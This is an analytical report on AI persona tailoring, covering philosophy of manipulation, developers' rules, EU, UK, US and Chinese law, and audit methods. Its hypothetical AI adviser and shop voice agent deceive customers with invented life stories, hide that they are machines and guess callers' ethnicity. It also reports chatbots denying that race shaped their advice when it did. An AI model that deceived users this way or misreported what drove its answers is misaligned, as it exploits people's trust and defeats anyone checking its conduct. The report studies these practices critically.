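The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out a problem with this account. People commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though both are hard to miss.

On another account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. A strict reading of this covers little beyond hypnosis and a kind of subliminal advertising found only in fiction, while a loose reading covers any influence other than giving reasons, which seems too broad. For example, people dress up for job interviews to make a better impression than one day's clothes can justify, but few people would call that manipulation.

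Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can be manipulated without having their reason bypassed. Gorin's example of such manipulation is very close to persona tailoring. A presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture in speeches so that religious conservatives will think he is like them. These voters reason sensibly from what they believe about the candidate, and the plan works only because they do.

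Accounts based on trickery explain this example better. On these accounts, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or a preoccupation with something that hardly matters. But they don't explain pressure as well, since a friend who sulks until he gets his way may not have tricked anybody.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) to help developers reduce harmful persuasion. They distinguish process harm, which comes from the method of persuasion, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. An AI that uses honest arguments to persuade someone to count calories does no process harm, but the outcome may be harmful if that person is already underweight. Manipulation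 does process harm even when the outcome is good, because it damages people's ability to decide for themselves.

El-Sayed and colleagues ranked methods of persuasion by their risk of process harm, and persona tailoring falls under several of them. Misrepresenting the AI's identity is a form of deception, which they place in the highest-risk group. Appealing to similarity and mirroring the user build rapport, which carries an intermediate risk. Fitting arguments to the person carries a lower risk, because it can mean giving people the reasons that matter to them. They describe the ranking as inexact and note that personal information can make a deception more effective. Their suggestion that an AI will win trust faster by pretending to share a user's interests is only a hypothesis.

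### The single-parent adviser

Suppose Dana, who is raising two children alone, asks an AI financial adviser what to do with $10,000 of savings. It recommends keeping half in an account she can draw on at any time and putting the rest in an investment fund. Whether the adviser has manipulated her depends on how it presents itself and how we define manipulation.

| What the adviser does | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | El-Sayed and colleagues |
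|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that Dana has no second income | No | No | No | No, this is rational persuasion |
| Says it is a single parent too, and she believes it | Yes, if it exploits a weakness | No | Yes | Yes, higher risk |
| Copies her accent without telling her | Yes, if it exploits a weakness | Yes, on the loose reading | Unclear | Unclear, intermediate risk |
| Plays a fictional single parent she chose from a menu | No | Yes, on the loose reading | No | Unclear, intermediate risk |

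An AI has no children, so its claim to be a single parent is always false. If Dana knows that the parent is a made-up character, the claim doesn't deceive her, just as a play doesn't deceive its audience. But it can deceive her even if she knows she is talking to software, because she may still assume that the story came from a real customer or employee.

If Dana believes the story, it misleads her because she is reasoning well. Someone who has brought up children on one income may have learned which investments are hard to get out of when the car breaks down. It is sensible to give weight to that experience, just as it was for Brock's paint customers to listen to a man who had done a job like theirs. So it is odd to call Dana's trust a weakness, as the hidden-influence account seems to require. The philosopher Massimo Renzo's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,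 fits better. He argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons and turn it against them.

Now suppose the adviser says nothing about children, but infers where Dana grew up and adopts the accent. It has told her nothing false, but the accent is no reason to buy a fund. The company could reply that every voice has some accent, so it had to choose one. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a passenger on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Likewise, having to choose an accent doesn't justify choosing one to make Dana less careful.

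In the philosopher Alan Strudler's view, an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. The company could tell Dana, "We chose this voice because customers trust people who sound like them." If she would then trust the adviser less, the accent would count as manipulative by this standard. The voice-clone experiments did not test such a warning.

Dana could also choose the single-parent character herself, from a menu that describes it as fictional. This would remove the deception and most of the secrecy. Many people want a persuasive coach to help them exercise or study, and wanting a sympathetic one to help with money isn't obviously wrong. But choosing a character doesn't mean accepting everything a company might do with it. If the character later said it would feel hurt by her moving her savings elsewhere, it would be pressuring her, even though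 she had chosen it.

If the fund is a good choice for Dana, the false story has done no outcome harm, but El-Sayed and colleagues would still find process harm, since she chose the fund partly because of a parent who doesn't exist. Most philosophers would agree that the deception counts against the adviser, though a large enough benefit might outweigh it. But Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because small manipulations help people get along, and Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it violates some separate right. A practical objection is that the story would have worked equally well for a bad fund, so Dana has learned nothing that would help her tell a good fund from a bad one.

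Finally, the adviser might earn a commission, which alone doesn't make it manipulative. If it tells Dana that the fund's managers pay it 1% of whatever she invests, she can take that into account. Hiding the commission is worse when the adviser also claims to be a single parent like her, because that suggests they have the same interests when their interests conflict.

Gorin goes further, arguing that a person can manipulate someone using only good arguments. In one example, a man stands to inherit money from his cousin, who believes that life without God isn't worth living. The man gives his cousin the best arguments against God's existence, hoping that the cousin will kill himself, and the cousin does. If Gorin is right, an adviser that gave Dana only sound arguments could still manipulate her if it gave them solely to earn its commission. But this view risks counting much ordinary selling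 as manipulative, including selling that leaves customers better informed.

The adviser may also have got its story from automated testing of personas, without anyone choosing it. If manipulation requires an intention, it is hard to say who manipulated her. Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influence exerted without care for whether it shows people real reasons. On this view, a company that told its software to maximise sales and never checked how could be responsible for manipulation it hadn't planned.

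### Don't human salespeople do the same?

Salespeople have long adopted a customer's way of talking, asked where she grew up and mentioned their own children. A company could fairly use this to defend mild mirroring by the adviser, but it doesn't excuse the false story, because a salesperson who invented children to win Dana's trust would also be deceiving her. A human sales team can also include single parents with real experience to share, whereas an AI has to make that experience up.

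Critics often object that AI adapts to people on a much larger scale than salespeople do. Scale matters more when the method is already harmful, since a dishonest persona can mislead customers across a country and not just in one shop. If copying one customer's speech wrongs nobody, doing the same with a million customers is wrong only if the copies together have some effect that one alone would not.

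A company's data can also give it an advantage over a salesperson, who may notice that a customer is upset but can't search millions of people for those who are. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report that, according to a leaked document, Facebook could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading and said it didn't use the research to target ads. The advantage is smaller when an AI has to guess a user's age or gender, since such guesses are often wrong, and larger when an assistant remembers what its user has confided.

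El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why AI persuasion poses new risks. The AI can adjust to each reply, it can work gradually over long conversations, and no human reviews most of what it writes. The first two are less new, since good salespeople also adjust to each reply and an insurance agent may know a family for decades. The lack of review is a bigger difference, although a company can store and search everything its AI writes, which it can't do with conversations in a shop.

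The best reply to the company is that an AI can present itself differently to each user without getting caught. A salesman who tells one customer that he is a widower and another that he is married has to worry that they will compare notes or that a colleague will overhear. Chatbot users usually talk to the chatbot alone and may not know that it tells other people something else. Liv's conflicting family histories came to light only because people posted their chats. Tailored personas therefore weaken one of the checks that discourage human persuaders from lying.

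The experiments so far give little reason to believe that personas are very effective, but these replies hold even if they aren't. A weak effect limits the harm an invented story can do, but the story is still deceptive.

### Developers' own rules

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids its models to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The rule belongs to the document's highest level, which neither users nor companies building on the models can override. The models may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if it addresses a broad audience, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use young Britons' money worries to stir up anti-government feeling.

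The rule applies even to people who ask for tailored persuasion. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says which candidate he favours and asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but not arguments tailored to him. OpenAI reasons that anyone could otherwise get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. So the user's choice isn't enough to justify tailored persuasion here, though it does make Dana's fictional adviser easier to defend.

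This rule is stricter than the ranking by El-Sayed and colleagues, who consider personalisation relatively low-risk. It also leaves most of AI's persuasive power in place, since tailoring political arguments makes them only slightly more persuasive on average. The rule may still be worthwhile as protection against messages that exploit someone's fears, whose effect an average over ordinary political arguments wouldn't capture.

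Dana's adviser falls outside the rule because it is selling a fund. The rule's examples also concern the message and its audience, not who the AI pretends to be. Susser and colleagues offer an argument for treating politics more strictly. They suggest that people may tolerate some outside influence on what they buy but should want less of it on how they vote, because making their own decisions matters more in politics.

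According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version also added a section discouraging language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. This could limit a persona that builds rapport, whatever it promotes. OpenAI updated the document again on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026, and its summaries of those updates mention no change to the political rule. The company accepts some adaptation. In January 2026 it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant better at adapting its tone to the conversation. Users could still choose a different style and adjust its warmth and emoji use in settings.

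Models don't always follow such rules. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and says its models don't yet meet it perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against written rules for their behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on the company's own document, Claude's Constitution. Both models are now old, and OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

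## What do consumer-protection, privacy and AI laws forbid?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States don't forbid an AI to resemble the person it is talking to. They do forbid some of the steps a company might take to create that resemblance, mainly lying to customers and guessing their ethnicity without consent. The rules mostly don't cover a company that chooses an accent because it sells more, if the company doesn't lie to customers.

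Suppose a shop selling household appliances in all three places launched a telephone voice agent in the autumn of 2026. The agent guesses each caller's age, ethnicity and region from the sound of their voice, then adopts a matching accent and life story. Amira, who is 68, rings from Marseille about a washing machine. The agent guesses that she is an older woman of Algerian descent. It takes on a Marseille accent, mentions that its own parents came from Oran, and adds that it has had the same machine at home for six years. It doesn't tell her it is an AI.

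### The invented life story

The EU's main law on sales tactics is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which proposes to replace the directive, notes that it applies to any trader who targets EU consumers from anywhere in the world.

Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it deceives people about certain matters, including the identity and status of the trader's agent, and is likely to make them take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An AI that says it has Algerian parents is lying about its identity, so the dispute would be about whether the lie was likely to affect Amira's decision. The threshold is fairly low. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that even entering a shop can count as such a decision, so staying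 on the line to hear the rest of the pitch might count too.

The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that they had any effect. One entry bans traders from falsely representing themselves as consumers, which the agent arguably does when it claims to own the washing machine. The wording covers false claims to be a consumer as well as hidden commercial motives. That weakens the defence the shop could raise, that the ban is meant for traders who hide that they are selling something and Amira knew she had rung a shop. Another entry bans false consumer endorsements.

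The invented family history in Oran isn't on the blacklist, although it could easily do more than the washing machine to win Amira's trust. To stop it, a regulator would have to argue that such a story is likely to change what people buy. Most experiments on matched personas have measured ratings or opinions rather than purchases, so they would be of limited help.

Amira's age may make the case easier. If a practice is likely to distort only the decisions of an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this, the directive judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. The shop would find it harder than a television advertiser to claim that it hadn't thought about pensioners, because its software labelled Amira as old before mentioning washing machines. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive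 goes further and allows authorities to judge a highly personalised practice from the viewpoint of the single person who received it.

The rules on aggressive practices are harder to apply. They cover harassment, coercion and undue influence (exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer). Using a friendly voice with a familiar accent doesn't usually do that. It would be different if Amira mentioned that her husband had just died and the agent replied that it was a widow too, then urged her to buy before the weekend. Authorities must consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

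British law is similar. The consumer rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 have applied since April 2025. They keep the bans on misleading and aggressive practices and on posing as a consumer, and they add circumstances to the factors that can make a person vulnerable, so a recent bereavement might count. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. Its first eight investigations under this power, opened in November 2025, concerned online pricing and sales pressure, such as added fees and countdown timers, not AI personas.

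The British Act also requires companies to make clear when they have paid for editorial content that promotes a product. Dzhingarov (2026), in *Adapting UK consumer protection for AI*, points out that an AI assistant drawing on an article's text may leave out this disclosure, because the label usually sits above or beside the article. This could happen without anyone breaking the law. If the shop's agent told a British caller that a magazine had praised the machine, the caller might not learn that the manufacturer had paid for the praise. Dzhingarov proposes labels that software can read, which would help with paid praise but not with a life story that the agent made up.

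### Guessing who the caller is

Privacy law applies before the agent tries to persuade Amira. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. For a shop, the only realistic exception is explicit consent, which Amira did not give.

In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. Voice systems are often poor at recognising accents, but a shop whose agent mistook an Italian caller for an Algerian one could not use the mistake as a defence.

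Age and region are ordinary personal data, so the shop can use them more freely. It still needs a legal basis, which could be its legitimate interest in selling appliances, and it must tell callers what it does with their data. If the shop uses the guesses for direct marketing, Amira can object and the shop must stop. A separate GDPR rule restricts decisions that software makes alone, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects. That would cover refusing her credit but probably not picking an accent.

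The UK kept nearly identical rules after leaving the EU. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13 by the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, examines how language models and AI agents change online advertising. Its main finding is that these systems create no new data-protection requirements, though they may change how companies have to apply existing ones. It warns that the systems can combine what people say with their past behaviour to infer things they never disclosed and would not expect anyone to infer. Companies need to know which inferences influence the advertising, including whether any involve sensitive data such as ethnicity.

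Two of the ICO's points about advertising in general apply directly to the shop, although the ICO doesn't discuss telephone sales. A company remains responsible for what its agent does with personal information, and a supplier's label or contract is not enough to show that a system complies. If the shop bought its agent from a software company, it would need evidence of what the agent infers about callers. The ICO also expects people to be able to understand how information from their prompts or inferred interests affects the ads they see. The shop could reasonably read this as a reason to explain its tailoring, though the report doesn't discuss accents.

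British enforcement has concentrated on how developers use data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten developers changed their practices after the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined them. Richard Nevinson of the ICO warned companies using agents that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO then asked for evidence about agents by November 20 to help it write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

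In the EU, Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025 for using people's data without a valid legal basis and failing to keep children out. Replika is designed to offer a persona that people grow fond of, but the authority did not rule on whether that persona was manipulative.

The EU's AI Act adds a second ban on guessing ethnicity, in force since February 2025. Companies may not use AI to categorise individuals by their biometric data in order to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Voice recordings become biometric data under the Act once software analyses the speaker's physical or behavioural characteristics, even if it doesn't identify them. The ban applies without proof of harm, and companies that break it or any of the Act's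 other bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The ban's list includes race but not age, region or ethnic origin. The GDPR names ethnic origin separately from race, so a court might have to decide whether "of Algerian descent" describes a race. The shop could also claim the exception for categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. That would probably fail, because software can sell washing machines without guessing a caller's descent.

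If the ban did not cover the guess, the agent would probably count as a high-risk system, because the Act classes biometric categorisation by sensitive traits as high-risk. High-risk systems need risk management, testing and human oversight. But an amending regulation, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed those duties until December 2027 for systems like this one.

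The shop could avoid the biometric rules by guessing from something other than the voice. Earlier studies found that language models could often infer people's country from their messages, and a telephone number or delivery address reveals a region without AI. The GDPR would still prohibit using those clues to infer ethnicity without consent.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Two other bans in the AI Act seem to fit the agent. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. But both require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, which makes the case against the shop harder to make.

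For the first ban, a regulator would have to establish a chain of facts:

1. The agent used one of the listed techniques.
2. This appreciably impaired Amira's ability to make an informed decision.
3. She therefore took a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision caused significant harm to her or someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

The life story meets the first condition because it is deceptive, but the accent alone may not. Amira can hear the accent, so it isn't plainly subliminal, although the experiments on natural voices suggested that people respond to similarities they don't notice. Whether the second and third conditions are met depends on how much weight she gave the story. The fourth isn't met if she ends up with a €400 washing machine that works, but it might be if the agent talked her into buying a €9,000 kitchen she can't afford on credit.

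Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One example in the guidelines is a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice to defraud someone. Another is a system that uses a person's data to write highly persuasive messages and influences their choices to the point of significant harm. The guidelines contrast these with lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

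The second ban applies even without deception, and Amira belongs to two of the groups it may protect. The text lists age, and the preamble gives ethnic minorities as an example of people in a vulnerable social situation. But a regulator would have to show that the agent exploited a vulnerability. As discussed in the case of Dana's financial adviser, feeling at ease with someone who shares your background is not obviously a weakness. Loneliness or difficulty in following a contract would be stronger grounds, but the agent's profile of Amira includes neither.

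The EU's amendment to the Act, which took effect on July 27, 2026, neither suspended nor deferred these bans, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It also banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but added nothing about personas.

Who would enforce the bans depends on who built the agent. Under the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's AI Office is solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. With some exceptions, the office also supervises that group's own use of those systems. National authorities supervise other companies that use them. A French authority would therefore deal with the shop, while the AI Office might deal with its supplier. No known case has yet tested either ban against an AI that imitates its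 customers.

### Telling callers that they face a machine

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has imposed four separate disclosure duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), these duties are meant to help people recognise AI and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* notes that one system can trigger more than one of them.

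| Duty | Who must comply | What it means for Amira |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | The provider of the system | The agent must say so |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form software can read | The provider | She would not hear the mark |
| Tell people that a system is categorising them by biometric data or recognising their emotions | The company using it | The shop must mention it |
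| Label deepfakes | The company using it | Depends on whether the voice passes for a real person's |

The first duty doesn't apply where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. The Commission's guidelines keep this exception narrow and take a strict view of what counts as a deepfake, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. The shop could hardly rely on the exception, because an agent with a local accent and a family in Oran is designed to seem less like a machine.

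The July amendment delayed only the second duty, and only for systems on the market before August 2, 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, stresses that the extra time does not cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The shop launched its agent in the autumn, so the delay does not apply to it.

The third duty comes closest to requiring the shop to disclose the tailoring. If the agent categorises callers by the sound of their voices, the shop must tell them that such a system is operating. It does not have to tell Amira her category, or that the accent she hears depends on it. The duty does not apply if the agent uses her area code instead.

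An agent could therefore meet the two duties most relevant to her by opening with "I'm the shop's AI assistant and I analyse callers' voices", and then carry on in a Marseille accent. The story about Oran would still be false, and consumer law would still apply to it. A legal duty to make such announcements doesn't show that they change how people respond.

### Advertising and politics

The EU's Digital Services Act already bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, and from profiling children for advertising. These rules cover services that publish users' content, mostly large websites such as social networks and marketplaces, but not a shop's own telephone line.

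The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), published in October, concludes that even for large platforms, the Act has so far failed to make it clearer whether their measures against harmful advertising work. It expects the growing use of AI to worsen the market's existing problems if nothing changes.

If the shop lent its agent to a political party, stricter rules could apply. An EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data directly from the person and obtained their explicit consent for this use. It may not profile people by ethnicity, religion or other sensitive traits, even with consent. It must also exclude anyone known to be more than a year below voting age.

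These restrictions were written to govern who is shown an advertisement. If a campaign sent every voter the same advertisement and changed only the speaker's accent to suit each voter, it could argue that it was not targeting anybody. The consent rules also apply only to online advertising, so an ordinary telephone call may fall outside them. The GDPR would still forbid the campaign from guessing voters' ethnicity or politics unless one of its exceptions applied.

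### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU have yet to take positions on it. The Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

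Article 10 would prohibit all traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their decisions. Unlike the AI Act, it would not require significant harm, so it might cover an agent that matches the customer's accent as well as one that tells a false story. But the shop would argue that a telephone call isn't an online interface. It would be much easier to apply the rule to the same agent inside the shop's app.

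Platforms are banned from advertising based on sensitive data, and Article 12 would extend that ban to other traders. An authority could use it against the agent only by treating the sales talk as an advertisement and the choice of accent as targeting. The article would cover targeting by age only where the trader knew with reasonable certainty that the consumer was a minor.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option favoured in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 contains no such ban. Consumer groups had asked for such protection. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, complains in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that companies sort people into profiles with labels such as "fragile senior" and use them to target individual weaknesses. The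 proposal does restrict personalised prices that are likely to harm people the trader knows to be vulnerable, so an agent that charged Amira more because of her age might break that rule.

The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. It would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with disability, and add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. A recently widowed caller could then qualify as vulnerable at any age.

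Enforcement would change more than the definitions would. National authorities now handle most consumer cases, but the Commission wants to investigate the largest cross-border ones itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that consumers would also gain a right to talk to a human in customer service. This right would let Amira leave her conversation with the AI agent, but only if she had realised she was talking to one.

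*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes many of the proposal's ideas but questions whether its text is clear and coherent enough to protect people effectively. It lists AI agents among the subjects that need closer attention as the proposal moves forward.

### United States

American federal law has no equivalent of the AI Act's bans, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as the elderly, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

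In 2014, long before current chatbots, the FTC applied this ban to invented people in a case against JDI Dating, a British company. New users of its dating sites soon received romantic messages that seemed to come from members living nearby. Many of the senders were fictional, and users had to pay for a membership before they could reply. The company agreed to pay $616,165. The fake profiles were a simple form of persona tailoring, since they appeared to share the user's location, but the FTC objected because the people did not exist.

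The FTC's rule against fake reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, also bans businesses from creating testimonials that misrepresent whether the speaker exists or has used the product. The rule covers spoken testimonials, so the agent's claim to have had the washing machine for six years would probably break it. A knowing violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. The claim about parents in Oran would instead fall under the general ban on deception, where a first offence normally brings an order to stop rather than a fine. As in Europe, that claim is harder to punish than the one about the product.

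The agent's developer faces less legal risk than the shop. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, a writing service whose AI tool could produce fake reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025. That decision concerned a supplier whose tool others might misuse, so it did not reduce the risk for a shop that lies to customers itself.

The FTC's other main power covers unfair practices, which need not involve a lie. The agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, so this test is easier to meet than one that considers each buyer separately. But if a matched accent leads people to buy good washing machines at a fair price, there may be no injury.

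In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they design and monitor companion chatbots, especially for children. The FTC issues such orders to gather information, not to accuse companies of breaking the law.

Several states have passed laws on bots, synthetic people and biometric data. Most of these laws would not cover the agent, often because legislators wrote them for a different product.

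| State law | What it requires | Does it reach the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2019) | No hiding that a bot is artificial in order to deceive people into a purchase or a vote | Probably not by telephone, since it covers online communication |
| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | Disclosure where a chatbot could pass for a human | Yes, until the agent says that it is an AI |
| Companion chatbot laws in New York (2025) and California (2026) | Disclosure and safety measures for people at risk of suicide | No, both exempt customer service |
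| New York's synthetic performer law (2026) | Disclosure of AI-generated people in advertisements | No, it exempts audio advertisements |
| Illinois' biometric privacy law (2008) | Written consent before a company collects a voiceprint | Possibly |
| Privacy laws in Virginia and several other states | Consent before a company processes data revealing ethnic origin | Yes, if the shop is large enough |

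The Illinois law poses the greatest threat to the shop because people can sue under it themselves, for $1,000 or more. In one such case, a customer sued McDonald's over a drive-through ordering AI much like the agent, alleging that it analysed voices for traits such as age, accent and national origin. In 2022 a federal judge let the main claim go ahead because the allegations, if true, could amount to collecting voiceprints. The judge did not find that McDonald's had collected any. A company would have a better defence if its software estimated accents without storing anything that could identify the speaker.

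How long these state laws will last is uncertain. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal state statutes, which remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. General laws against deception are less likely targets than laws written specifically for AI.

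### China

China regulates human-like personas more directly. Its interim measures on human-like AI interaction took effect in July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction, and they forbid providers from emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. They exclude ordinary customer service unless it involves such interaction. A single call about a washing machine probably wouldn't be covered, but an agent that called Amira every week to ask about her grandchildren might be.

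### When the similarity is truthful and disclosed

The shop could remove the illegal parts one at a time. Each row in this table describes a version of the agent that is less deceptive or less intrusive than the one before.

| Version of the agent | Main legal problem |
|---|---|
| Guesses ethnicity by voice, matches the accent, invents a life story and hides that it is an AI | Breaks consumer and privacy law in the EU and UK, the EU's disclosure rules, and US law on deception |
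| The same, but says that it is an AI | The story still misleads, and the guess about ethnicity still lacks consent |
| Drops the story | The guess about ethnicity remains unlawful in the EU and UK, and in some US states |
| Guesses only region, from the caller's number, and matches the accent without explaining why | No clear breach |
| The same, but explains the accent and lets callers change it | Almost certainly lawful |

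The last version deceives nobody. The agent might say, "I'm an AI, and I'm using a southern accent because you're calling from Marseille. Would you like a different voice?" The shop would still have to explain in its privacy notice how it uses the telephone number, and respect objections. Apart from that, using the accent would be roughly like answering French callers in French.

It is harder to judge the version above it, where the agent admits to being an AI but doesn't mention the accent. The EU's disclosure rules don't require it to, since an area code isn't biometric data. The AI Act's bans require significant harm. In the United States, the FTC would need to show either a misleading impression that matters to buyers or a substantial injury. The strongest argument against the shop probably rests on the 2005 directive's general clause, which prohibits practices that fall short of professional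 diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's decisions. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that a cognitive bias can impair the judgement of even a reasonably well-informed and observant consumer, so a regulator could argue that a familiar accent exploits such a bias.

The shop's own records could supply much of the evidence. Suppose it had randomly given callers a matched or a standard accent and found that 22% of those who heard the matched accent bought something, compared with 20% of those who heard the standard one. With enough callers, that would show that the matched accent made about two in every hundred buy when they otherwise would not have. No published experiment on matched accents is as directly relevant to this shop's customers. Without such a test, the regulator would have to rely on the laboratory studies, which offer it little support.

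A practice isn't unfair just because it changes people's decisions, though. Pleasant music, good lighting and a charming sales assistant also raise sales, and shops have never had to explain them to customers. A regulator would have to show why matching a customer's accent is worse. The regulator would object to the secrecy and the shop would reply that it had to choose some accent, much as in the arguments about Dana's adviser. European courts have not yet ruled on the question.

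## How can persona tailoring be detected, and do warnings protect people?

Auditors can detect persona tailoring by sending many matched test users to the same AI and comparing the personas they encounter. A single user cannot make that comparison, and most of the tools platforms use against fake content do not check for tailoring. Warnings have so far offered little protection. In experiments on targeted advertising, they removed only a small part of the advantage gained from targeting, and research on chatbots suggests that people argue less with a partner they believe to be an AI.

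### What one user can see

A caller from Marseille who hears a Marseille accent cannot tell whether callers from Lille hear it too.

Political advertisers have benefited from the same blind spot, since their posts can stay hidden from everyone outside the target group. According to *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025), Donald Trump's 2016 campaign reportedly showed African American voters advertisements about Hillary Clinton's old remark on "super predators" to discourage them from voting. An advertisement has a fixed text that a recipient can save and send to a journalist, but a chatbot writes each reply afresh, so two users who compared replies would find differences even without tailoring.

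Asking the chatbot whether it tailored its answer doesn't help either. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 invented requests to seven chatbots, asking which universities to apply to or which neighbourhoods to live in. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned an organisation or pastime associated with a racial group, and some were written in a dialect. They then asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its suggestions.

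For users who were not white, the suggestions leaned toward places with more people of the user's race, even when the chatbot denied that race had influenced them. When GPT-4o told Black users that race had played no part, the neighbourhoods it had suggested were on average 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% for requests that gave no clue to race. When it admitted an influence, the figure was 35.6%. So a user couldn't take a denial as proof that race had no effect. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may report what influenced their answers more accurately, but a user would still have no way to check.

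### Building a paired-profile audit

In a paired-profile audit, many test accounts make the same requests and differ only in a signal of identity. If the replies they receive differ by more than chance would produce, the signal caused the difference.

The auditor first writes profiles that differ in the trait being tested but match in everything else that might matter, such as the age of the account, the device, the budget and, especially, the wording of every message. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, found that what people brought to the conversation affected the replies of Replika and Character.AI more than who they were. If one test user sounds lonelier than the other, the auditor may mistake a reaction to loneliness for a reaction to age.

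Audit results can also depend on whether a test profile conveys a user's age through a direct statement, a first name or an earlier conversation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six ways of conveying the same identity. On questions about benefits, models treated people under 35 and people over 54 significantly differently when users stated their age in a message, but not when the models got the same information in any of the other five ways. On another set of questions, two of the cues produced significant age differences in opposite directions. An audit that uses only first names could therefore miss a system's strong reaction to another cue.

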